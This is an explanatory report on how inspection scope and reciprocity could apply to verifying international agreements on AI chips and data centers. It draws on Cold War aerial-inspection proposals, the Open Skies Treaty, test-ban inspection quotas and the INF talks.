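# Inspection scope and reciprocity in the verification of AI compute

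## What is inspected, and what do scope and reciprocity mean?

AI compute means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the data centers that house them. States that agreed to limit or monitor advanced AI would want verification, which is the process of judging whether the other parties to an agreement comply. Since 2023, researchers have published a small body of work on how states could do this by checking each other's compute. Inspection is the part of verification in which people go and look. How useful an inspection is depends on its scope, meaning what inspectors are allowed to reach. Parties' willingness to be inspected depends largely on reciprocity, meaning that each accepts inspection in return for inspecting the others.

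No agreement now gives one state the right to inspect another's AI data centers. The United States and China have discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the field, found that international proposals for controlling compute are still concepts or early negotiating positions. The domestic rules it examined rely on figures that companies report themselves. Claims about how well inspectors would do in a data center are therefore based on design arguments and older treaties, mostly those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

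### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and the best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on one job. A data center is the facility that houses one or more clusters and provides their power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between clusters and data centers. The distinction matters to inspectors because a well-known data center could contain a cluster that its owner never reported.

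In a training run, a cluster processes data and adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, until the model performs well. Baker and colleagues call a run large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that the most advanced developers were already near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, also requires chips. An agreement might cover training, inference or both.

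Inspecting compute is more practical than inspecting data or code because chips are harder to hide. Data and code also shape what a model can do, but anyone can copy them and store the copy in very little space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for working through compute. Advanced AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physically conspicuous. A state can deny chips to others, as export controls already do, but it can hardly recall an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Production is also concentrated, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Electricity is another candidate for inspection, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude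 on much more of the economy.

A chip count is only a proxy for how a country uses its chips. An inspector who has counted them all knows how much computing the country could do in a month, but not yet what computing it has done.

### The two tasks of verification

Agreements of this kind usually begin with declarations. A declared site is a facility that a party has reported under the agreement, and an undeclared site is one that it should have reported but did not. Verifiers must check that declared sites are used as declared and that no undeclared sites exist.

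Better ways to verify declared clusters may not help find undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a method for declared clusters. The verifier captures all the traffic in and out of a data center, reduces it to short digital fingerprints and timestamps them. If asked later, the operator must show that its declared workloads match the recorded traffic. Even a much-improved version of this method would not apply to unreported clusters, which the paper excludes from its scope.

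The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For years it concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. After undeclared material and activities were found in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the agency began in 1993 to strengthen its checks on whether declarations were complete as well as correct. That work led in 1997 to a model "additional protocol", under which a state gives the agency access to more information, sites and locations.

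The wider access under the protocol looks necessary for the agency to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, but it is not sufficient. In 2018, 174 states had a comprehensive agreement in force and 129 of them also had the protocol, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The agency reached that conclusion for 70 states. For the other 104, it could vouch only for declared material. In 2024, the weaker conclusion still applied to at least 92 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 31 had no protocol, and the agency was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed in the other 61.

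Limits on scope therefore do the most harm to the second task, checking that there are no undeclared sites. Suppose an agreement opened only half of a country's provinces. Inspectors could check the declared sites in those provinces as well as before, but even one closed province would undermine an assurance that the country had no undeclared sites. In nuclear inspections, the IAEA already aims to detect undeclared activities in a state as a whole only under comprehensive agreements, not under those that cover only listed items or facilities.

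Baker and colleagues add a reason why strength in the first task cannot make up for weakness in the second. Let *p*₁ be the chance of detecting misuse at a declared site and *p*₂ the chance of detecting an undeclared one. A state that means to cheat will take the safer route, so the chance of catching it is roughly the smaller of the two:

*P* ≈ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

If *p*₁ were 0.9 and *p*₂ were 0.2 (invented figures), the regime would catch about one violation in five, and raising *p*₁ to 0.99 would not improve that rate. The formula leaves out the cost of building a secret data center, which might lead a cheater to use declared ones instead. It also ignores the possibility that a cheater could combine small violations of both kinds.

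It is uncertain how many AI chips could be kept at hidden sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and located the data centers holding about 15 percent of them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so an intelligence service would presumably find more. Its researchers also traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, but this doesn't establish where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. They judge that as violations come to require less computing, the search for hidden capacity will fail before any other part of verification, leaving inspectors to monitor only what states choose to show them.

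States can also search without site visits. National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, such as satellites, which do not need the other side's permission for access. The United States and Russia have relied on them for most of the information they needed to verify arms control agreements, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report of the US Congressional Research Service. For AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because so few firms make the chips. Both methods reduce the work of inspectors but do not eliminate it, because satellites show only the outside of a building and a register of new chips does not locate the millions already sold. Seven of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten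 compared include on-site inspectors.

### Five dimensions of scope

Scope has at least five dimensions, and a state can be generous on one while giving away little on another.

Negotiators tend to argue over territory first. Comprehensive nuclear agreements cover peaceful nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. Including activities under a state's control anywhere would matter a good deal for AI, since a developer can rent computing capacity in another country and so avoid rules that apply only within its own borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns about this workaround.

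Facility type determines which buildings within that territory count. The rules might cover only the largest training clusters, for example, or also smaller ones, military ones and chip factories. A data center below a size cut-off is out of scope rather than undeclared, because nobody had a duty to report it. A narrow reporting rule therefore makes the second task look easier, even though the chips are still there. Scher and Thiergart caution that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large training run.

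Depth of access is how much an inspector may see once at the site. On a shallow visit, inspectors stay at the fence. On a deeper one, they count chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think they could begin doing immediately. Even deeper access would let verifiers examine what the chips are computing, but many of the devices for doing that confidentially do not yet exist. Choosing the depth of access involves a transparency-security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets or weaknesses to a rival.

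The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that let the host shroud or restrict sensitive items while still answering the compliance question. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that entered into force in 2011, a host could cover the warheads on a missile as long as inspectors could still count them, as Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets a host shroud equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. Some of these measures would work poorly for AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant hides little that an inspector needs, but in a data center the computers are what is being inspected, and logging them off might leave the inspector with only a chip count.

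Treaties often set the frequency of inspections with a quota, the number a party may carry out, or must accept, in a given period. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Quotas mostly govern routine inspections, which are scheduled or quota-based visits to declared sites that require no suspicion of a violation. Some AI proposals go well beyond periodic visits. For example, the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as technically sufficient begins with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips.

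Notice is the warning that the host receives. It matters most in a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place, declared or not, where another party suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets any party request one at "any facility or location" under another party's jurisdiction or control, with as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to provide access within the requested perimeter, so even with the minimum warning it can have five days in all. That is ample time to stop a training run and delete its files. Removing thousands of installed chips would be harder to conceal, and within 12 hours of the team's arrival the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site.

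A state requesting a challenge inspection must also identify the place and give the grounds for its concern. The right to inspect any site is therefore most useful to a state that can find suspicious sites through its own intelligence. For the second task, challenge rights and national technical means are complements, and a state with poor satellites benefits less from the same treaty text.

### Four senses of reciprocity

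States may mean different things when they call an arrangement reciprocal. Under equal rights, each party has the same entitlements under the same rules, whether or not it uses them. For example, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection of any other. Under equal numbers, each side carries out and accepts the same number of visits, as the United States and Russia did in 2011 when each used its full allowance of 18. Under equal shares, each side opens the same proportion of its sites. Equal burdens would mean that each side bears about the same expense, disruption and exposure of secrets. This is the hardest of the four to write into a treaty, because negotiators can count visits and sites but have no agreed unit for measuring secrets.

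Two states with different numbers of data centers cannot open both an equal number and an equal share of them to inspection. Suppose one state has 40 declared data centers and another has 10, and each accepts 10 visits a year to different sites. The smaller state then opens all its sites, while the larger one opens a quarter. If both opened a quarter, the smaller state would receive two or three visits a year while its inspectors made ten, and the larger state could object that it was hosting four times as many inspections as it carried out.

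Even the number of visits can mislead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year for 35 Russian sites, with its predecessor START I, which allowed 28 for 70 sites in Russia and three other former Soviet republics. The number of visits fell by about a third, but visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51. Admiral Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, claimed "almost twice as many inspections per facility". His figure holds if each of the ten visits to bases with deployed weapons counts double, because each gathered data that had taken two inspections under the old treaty. The treaty's equal quotas did not stop Russia from refusing US inspections and announcing the suspension of its participation in 2023 (NTI, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*).

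## How did aerial inspection proposals set the area and the exchange?

Between 1955 and 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals for photographing each other's territory from the air. Each proposal had to set how much land each side would open and what it would get in return. The two governments agreed on none of them, but their papers show in some detail how rivals bargain over scope when each suspects that the other will learn more. In 1992, a larger group of states signed a treaty on observation flights that opened every member's whole territory instead of limited zones. Disputes over restricted areas were later among the reasons its two largest members withdrew.

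### Eisenhower's offer of 1955

The United States made the first proposal, which became known as Open Skies, at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. President Eisenhower's *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) set out an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments", then let the other photograph its entire territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Eisenhower presented the plan as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards fuller inspection. It did not limit any weapons, and he admitted that nobody had found an inspection method that could ensure that nuclear weapons were eliminated.

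The proposal offered both sides equal rights, but the United States was likely to learn more from it. Boulden, in *Open Skies*, writes that the United States meant the proposal to test how serious the Soviet Union was about disarmament and, if it succeeded, to reduce the secrecy around Soviet military activities. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, Eisenhower similarly reasoned that the United States had more to gain than to lose from mutual transparency because the Soviet Union was a closed society.

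Nikita Khrushchev, the leader of the Soviet Communist Party, saw the offer in much the same way. He spoke to Eisenhower at the buffet that evening, and the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) describes his reaction as "100 percent negative". He argued that overflights would do nothing for disarmament or security and would only let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. This objection has some force, because a photograph that would reveal preparations for an attack also gives the other side's planners the exact position of a target.

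According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Khrushchev also called the offer impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked Eisenhower to accept a Soviet plan of 10 May instead. That plan would put inspectors at control posts in large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could see troops massing. Eisenhower replied that he would take the Soviet plan if the Soviets took his. The two plans differed a good deal in scope, because inspectors at fixed posts see what passes through places the host knows they are watching, while a photographic aircraft also covers everything in between.

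In a letter that September, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, also objected that the American offer covered only the two powers' territory and left out their allies. Many American bombers then operated from allied countries around the Soviet Union, so opening only the United States would have left an important part of its striking force uninspected. The Soviet Union kept most of its long-range forces at home. In October, the United States proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, which would have included its overseas bases, and Eisenhower agreed to accept the ground posts the Soviet Union had proposed alongside the flights. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955), he also said that he did not regard the plan as a cure-all. The Soviet Union still rejected the plan.

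The refusal continued after the concession on bases, so the bases were probably not the main obstacle. A better explanation, from Finkelstein's *Arms inspection* (1962), is that Soviet strategic strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and that the Soviet system of government relied on secrecy too. Equal rights to fly would therefore have placed a heavier burden on Moscow. Finkelstein doubted that even an open society like the United States could easily accept inspection that might compromise industrial and commercial secrets. The same doubt applies to privately owned data centers. He also suggested that both governments may at times have chosen to disagree about inspection when they were not ready to bargain over weapons.

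In March 1956, the United States then proposed a demonstration over a much smaller area, with each country opening an equal strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide. Each strip would have covered less than 1 percent of the country's territory. The Soviet Union also rejected this proposal. The smaller area would have exposed less information, but it would still have set a precedent for foreign aircraft photographing Soviet territory.

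### The European zone of 1956

Eight months later, the Soviet Union made its own offer, declaring on 17 November 1956 that it was ready to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 km on either side of the line between the forces of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. According to NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956), the western side of this zone would include all of West Germany and the Low Countries, substantial portions of France and parts of eastern England. The eastern side would include East Germany, most of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and a small portion of the Soviet Union.

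The zone was equally deep on both sides, but it covered only a small corner of the Soviet Union and none of the United States. Almost all the land open to inspection would have belonged to their allies. Western governments would have learned more about Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, which mattered for warning of an attack on West Germany, but little about the bomber bases deep inside the Soviet Union that had worried the Americans and prompted Open Skies. Soviet planners could have photographed the home territory of several NATO members.

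The declaration limited the flights to the parts of Europe where the two alliances had forces. If this meant only places with foreign troops, the eastern half of the zone might have shrunk to the four countries where the Soviet Union acknowledged having forces: East Germany, Poland, Hungary and Romania. Virtually all of Western Europe would still have been included, because foreign troops were stationed throughout it. The declaration did not fix the zone's northern and southern limits or explain how the flights would work. In July, Jules Moch, the French disarmament delegate, had suggested a broader compromise that added Scandinavia, Thrace, the Middle East, and small zones inside the United States and the Soviet Union.

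NATO's analysts were suspicious of the declaration's timing because it appeared at the height of the world's reaction to the Soviet intervention in Hungary, but they judged that the aerial offer at least ostensibly met the United States halfway on a point it had called vital. They could not tell whether the Soviet Union would agree to the flights without the declaration's other demands, which included a one-third cut in the four powers' forces in Germany during 1957 and the closure of all foreign bases within two years. If the Soviet Union insisted on the whole package, the West would have had to weaken its military position in Europe and open its own airspace in exchange for aerial inspection of Eastern Europe.

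### The zones traded in London in 1957

On 30 April 1957, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, presented a larger offer to a United Nations disarmament subcommittee in London. It kept a zone in Europe and added one in the Far East and North America. *Russian Plan*, a press report of the announcement, listed eastern Siberia, Kamchatka and Sakhalin on the Soviet side, and Alaska and the western United States on the American side. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) gives the Soviet boundaries more exactly. Western aircraft could have photographed Soviet land east of the 108th meridian, roughly everything beyond Lake Baikal, and a small strip along the European border west of the 25th.

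Harold Stassen, who led the American delegation, objected in his *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* that Zorin's proposed Far Eastern and American zone would include only 32 percent of Soviet territory but 77 percent of the United States. The two areas were almost equal, at roughly 7.2 million square kilometres each, because the Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres and the United States, with Alaska, about 9.4 million. Zorin could therefore call his offer reciprocal by area, while Stassen could define reciprocity as opening equal shares of each country's territory.

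The more serious complaint was about what the areas contained. Stassen described the Soviet part as relatively undeveloped, with relatively few military forces. The American part had nuclear testing sites, a major atomic plant, and many large air bases and key defense industries. The N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Offer on Arms* reported that officials in Washington also told reporters the Siberian territory might have few military installations. The association's *Open Sky Plan* reported the London *News Chronicle*'s complaint that Soviet planes would get a good look at the whole of America while Western planes got half a look at Russia.

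The CIA's draft appraisal, written on 6 May, was less dismissive of Siberia. It found that inspecting the European strip would be of little or no value for warning of a surprise attack on the United States, but it saw more value in inspecting the land east of Lake Baikal, the part of the Soviet Union closest to America. Given the range of Soviet bombers at the time, an effective surprise attack probably required access to this region. If the bombers could not launch from there, they would have to come through a narrower approach, which would make American air defense simpler. However, only a relatively small part of the Soviet long-range force was permanently based in the region, and the Soviet Union could move bombers in or out at short notice. The benefit of inspecting the region therefore depended on how often Western aircraft could fly, which the Soviet offer did not specify.

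Inspecting an empty area can thus be worthwhile if an attacker would have to use it and inspectors can return often enough to catch the attacker there. Inspecting an area full of factories may reveal little about an imminent attack but a great deal about a country's industry and targets. The value of inspecting a given area therefore depended on the purpose of the inspection, which the two sides had not agreed on. The same difficulty would be greater for AI compute, because large data centers occupy very little land and two regions of equal size could contain very different numbers of chips.

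Stassen suggested that the inspection zones should cover similar areas in the two sides' "collective security areas", open similar percentages of the United States and the Soviet Union, and have comparable significance. The United States could not have met the first two conditions with its own land alone, because a third of the Soviet Union is about 7.5 million square kilometres and a third of the United States is only about 3.1 million. The phrase "collective security areas" allowed allied territory to count, so Canada could have supplied the missing 4.4 million by opening more than a third of its land. Stassen did not set a numerical measure of comparable significance and left it to further negotiation.

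American policy hardened in June. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Position Paper* directed negotiators to begin by proposing the whole of the Soviet Union in exchange for the continental United States, Alaska and, if it consented, Canada. If the Soviets refused, the United States would accept a smaller zone "in order to start an inspection technique". This zone covered everything north of the Arctic Circle except Sweden and Finland, plus Alaska and the Aleutian Islands on the American side, and Kamchatka, the Kurile Islands and Soviet territory east of the 160th meridian on the Soviet side. Negotiators could not trade more American territory for more Soviet territory without a new decision in Washington. The fallback would have opened much less of Siberia than Zorin had offered, and in return it kept the continental United States south of Canada entirely closed.

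Europe had to be handled separately because the land belonged to allies who wanted a say. In July, the Standing Group, NATO's senior military body, advised that the 35th meridian was the minimum acceptable eastern limit. At the latitude of Moscow, this is more than 600 km further east than the strip Zorin had offered. *Disarmament* (Spaak, 1957), a telegram from NATO's secretary general to the Western delegations, records the members' differing demands. Italy would open its peninsula if the zone also covered Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia and northern Albania. West Germany opposed overlapping radars and, in the opening phase, mobile ground teams, because it feared something close to demilitarization of its territory.

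The Standing Group also concluded that air inspection alone would favor the Soviet Union, even if both sides photographed each other on equal terms. Soviet spies could check on the ground whatever photographs of Western Europe had revealed, while the West had fewer chances to do so in the East. The group therefore wanted ground inspection to accompany the flights. It also wanted all-Western crews over Soviet territory, because using the best Western cameras and electronics with joint crews would have exposed the equipment to the Soviet Union.

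John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, presented the Western plan on 2 August 1957. Papers Past's *West's Plan on Arms*, a press account from the following day, reports that the Soviet Union could either open all its territory to inspection in return for all of the United States and Canada, or open the Arctic zone. If it accepted either, the West would suggest inspecting Europe from Ireland to the Urals or, failing that, a limited European area. Zorin received the plan coolly and asked why anyone should inspect the Arctic, where there was not a living soul. Western critics had said much the same about Siberia three months earlier.

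### The Arctic veto of 1958

The Arctic proposal returned in April 1958, after the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council that American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons were flying towards its frontiers. The United States answered with a draft resolution calling for an international inspection zone in the Arctic. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), sent on 28 April, Eisenhower presented the zone as a way to ease fears of a massive surprise attack, which both countries were increasingly able to carry out.

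The Council voted on 2 May. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1958), ten members supported the American draft, but the Soviet Union, the only member opposed, used its veto as a permanent member to block it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, said that inspection would precisely meet the concern the Soviet Union had raised. Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, replied that it did not solve the problem and accused the United States of making propaganda to draw attention away from its bombers. The Council then rejected a Soviet draft calling for an end to the flights, with one vote in favor, nine against and one abstention.

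The lopsided vote reflected the Council's membership more than the fairness of the exchange. A zone drawn as in the 1957 American paper would have opened the Soviet naval bases around Murmansk, north of the Arctic Circle, but no part of the United States outside Alaska. It would also have let observers watch the shortest route between the two countries without grounding any of the bombers that the Soviet Union had complained about. But warning of an attack across the Arctic would have been useful to both sides, and the Soviet Union asked in its draft for a limit on flights without proposing different boundaries or offering any inspection in exchange.

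By this point, the two governments had proposed inspecting whole territories, small test strips, zones of equal depth on either side of a line, zones of equal area, and a thinly populated region on their shared approach route. Whichever measure one side chose, the other could point to something it left out. Soviet fears about ulterior purposes also seem to have had some basis, because Stassen argued inside the administration that a European zone could be a first step toward loosening the Soviet hold on the Eastern European states.

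### Whole-territory access under the Treaty on Open Skies

The United States revived the idea in May 1989, this time proposing flights over both NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Canada made a trial flight over Hungary in January 1990, and formal talks began soon afterwards. The two sides still disagreed about how much territory to open. According to the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the treaty, the first negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union did not drop its opposition to opening all of a nation's territory until November 1991. The Soviet state was then within weeks of dissolution, so it is hard to separate the effect of better treaty design from that of a political collapse that had already weakened the case for secrecy.

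The United States, like the Soviet Union, was more worried about being photographed than its public statements implied. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the US intelligence community was at first unenthusiastic about the treaty because it feared Soviet espionage and competition for its satellite funding. It became more supportive when it saw that superior technology might let it collect more than the Soviets could. The Senate committee asked how well security precautions would limit the loss of sensitive or proprietary information from American sites.

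Members signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002. Its central rule opened each member's entire territory to observation, including islands and territorial waters. A host could restrict a flight for reasons of flight safety, but not for national security. Opening all territory removed the bargaining over boundaries that had occupied negotiators in the 1950s. The treaty instead limited observation through the number of flights, the quality of the cameras and the procedure for each visit.

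Two quotas limited the number of flights. A state's passive quota was the number of flights it had to accept each year, and its active quota was the number it could carry out, which could not exceed its passive quota. The United States had a passive quota of 42, but during the first three years members did not have to accept more than 75 percent of their passive quotas, which came to 31 flights for the United States. Russia and Belarus, which counted as a single party for the quotas, also had 31 flights available over their territory. The United States was entitled to eight of these because other members wanted the rest.

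These quotas created equal entitlements, but the flights requested were uneven. In 2005, only two flights over the United States were requested, both by Russia and Belarus, although it was obliged to accept many more. Almost every NATO member wanted to observe Russia, but few had a reason to observe one another. The link between active and passive quotas partly compensated Russia, because it could carry out as many flights in total as it had to host, spread across the members it wanted to observe.

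For each mission, the observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. That was enough time for the host to move a vehicle under cover or postpone an exercise, but not to conceal an airfield. The team then submitted a flight plan, and the host could check the aircraft and its sensors against the agreed standard. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself (the "taxi option"). Host personnel travelled on board.

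The treaty capped the resolution of the photographs at 30 cm, enough to tell a tank from a truck. All sensors had to be commercially available to every member. These rules addressed the Standing Group's concern in 1957 that joint crews would see its best equipment. If everyone uses the same permitted cameras, no state has to reveal better ones, and none gains much from owning them. For AI compute, such photographs, like satellite images, would show only the outside of a data center.

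Any member could obtain the images from any flight for the cost of copying them. Members made 67 flights in the first treaty year and 74 in 2004, so a small country with one or two flights of its own could study pictures from dozens of others. The shared archive was probably the most valuable part of the treaty for states without reconnaissance satellites. It also meant that a picture of Russia taken by one NATO member was available to all of them.

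### Restrictions and withdrawals

Under the treaty, members could not refuse flights on security grounds, but they found other ways to restrict them. In 2014, Russia limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. Aircraft could still enter, but a single mission could photograph less of the area. Russia cited air traffic and safety, the kind of reasons the treaty recognized.

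The dispute near Georgia was about what counted as a border. The treaty required observation aircraft to stay at least 10 km from the border of any state that had not joined. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, and it applied the 10 km rule along its border with them. Most other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty. Accepting the rule there would have implied accepting that the regions were independent.

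Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights over its territory. The dispute then blocked agreement on the quotas for 2018, and regular flights stopped that year for every member, including those that had no part in it. By Russia's account, Turkey had also denied access in February 2016, when it refused a flight over areas next to Syria and over NATO air bases.

The United States responded more narrowly to the Kaliningrad limit. From January 2018, it restricted the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrew overnight stops for Russian crews at two air bases. Both limits capped flight distance over a detached piece of territory, but they were not equal in value. Kaliningrad lies between two NATO members and would matter at once in a European war, while Hawaii has important military sites but is thousands of kilometres from Russia's main area of concern. The treaty had been designed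 to avoid this problem of matching one zone against another, which had also arisen in 1957.

It is hard to judge whether this response worked. In September 2019, Russia denied the United States and Canada a flight over a military exercise in central Russia, so the American measures had not discouraged new restrictions. In February 2020, however, Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight over Kaliningrad go beyond the limit. The American restrictions may have contributed, but by then the United States had also been considering withdrawal for several months, which gave Russia a separate reason to appear cooperative.

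In-kind restrictions are more justified when both sides can easily reverse them and the state being punished values the access it loses. The American measures met the first condition but only partly met the second. They also reduced total observation under a treaty whose purpose was observation. A state that responds to a closed area by closing one of its own makes the burdens more equal, but it does not recover the information it wanted. Once both sides have restrictions in place, each can describe its own as a reply to the other's.

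On 22 May 2020, the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and it left six months later. Russia's restriction had been partial, but the withdrawal closed all American territory to Russian flights. The European members could still fly over Russia and share the images. Russia asked for guarantees that they would not pass the images to the United States, and said that it did not receive them. Without such guarantees, the United States could in effect still observe Russia through its allies, while Russia had lost its own access to the United States. Russia announced its departure in January 2021 and left that December.

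The 32 states that remained in the treaty could still observe one another, but not Russia, which most of them had joined to observe. The United States still had its satellites, and offered to share some intelligence with its European allies to make up for the loss. Ukraine, which had no comparable satellites, had argued in 2019 against an American withdrawal because it feared that Russia would reduce or ban the flights.

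## How did on-site inspection treaties choose the places?

Aerial photographs show little of what happens underground or inside a building, so the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over visits on the ground. In the early 1960s, they argued about how many visits each would accept to places that nobody could name in advance, but they never agreed on a number. Under the treaty they signed in 1987, inspectors could visit only the sites on an agreed list. Earlier that year, the United States had demanded access to any suspect site, but it dropped the demand once the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it.

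### The test-ban quota

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to end all nuclear tests. Distant instruments detected an underground test mainly as a tremor, which seismologists could not always distinguish from an earthquake. Inspections were meant to find out which had happened. According to Jozef Goldblat's chapter on test bans in *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments* (Sur, 1992), inspectors would search the area for radioactivity, unusual heat, fresh craters and vehicle tracks. To prove that a test had taken place, they would have to drill a hole and find radioactive samples.

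The places to inspect would depend on where tremors occurred, so the two sides negotiated the number of inspections instead. At first, Western governments wanted to inspect every tremor that the instruments could not identify, while the Soviet Union wanted the right to refuse any inspection. They then agreed in principle that each country would accept a guaranteed annual quota of inspections. The West wanted to base the quota on the average number of unidentified tremors in a country, but the Soviet Union insisted that the quota was a political matter.

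According to Time's chronology of the talks, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union replied in August 1960 with an offer of three, which it withdrew in November 1961. It returned to a similar number in December 1962 because of a misunderstanding. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official record of arms control under President Kennedy, describes two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten, and an aide who was present confirmed this.

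By February 1963, the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three. A press report that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years. That would have been slightly more than four a year, little more than one above the Soviet upper figure of three.

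Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that three and seven were each a political judgment about how much remaining doubt a government should accept, not a finding from seismology. Suppose that 70 unexplained tremors a year looked alike and that five of them were illegal tests (invented figures). Seven inspections chosen at random would reach at least one of the tests about 42 percent of the time, and three inspections about 20 percent. A government would still have to decide whether a 42 percent chance is enough. The calculation also leaves out the risk to the host, and Khrushchev often said that more than three visits would amount to spying.

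Even if the negotiators had agreed on a quota, they might not have reached a treaty. Goldblat writes that they had not seriously considered how inspections would work, although the procedures were far more controversial than the quota. He also doubts that inspectors would have found much, since a small, well-hidden explosion might leave no trace on the surface and the search area could be very large. He thinks inspections would have worked mainly as a deterrent, because a violator would probably have to refuse the visit and accept the political consequences.

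On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the two or three inspections he had offered, according to a telegram from the American negotiator Averell Harriman in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Harriman and his British colleague saw no use in arguing, so they offered a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The three governments signed it on 5 August. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In August, the United States also began preparing a series of higher-yield underground tests.

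An AI agreement could avoid the problem in the same way, by covering only data centers large enough for satellites to find. But developers would then have a reason to move work to smaller sites.

### The retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

The next US-Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons also did without inspectors. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that the two countries checked their 1972 agreements on missile defenses and long-range missiles only by national technical means, such as satellites. Satellites were good at counting fixed launchers, but they were less suited to verifying the limits on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) negotiated in the 1980s, because the main Soviet missile at issue, the SS-20, had a mobile launcher.

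In March 1987, when the two sides expected to keep 100 warheads each, the United States proposed that inspectors could visit any suspect facility at short notice and that the host could not refuse. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* quoted an official who accepted that the Soviets could in principle demand to enter CIA headquarters. The United States would then demand to visit the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and the official expected this threat to restrain Moscow, which had more to lose. The plan also included about 200 resident inspectors on each side, at six to 14 facilities. Few American officials believed that the Soviet Union would accept all of it.

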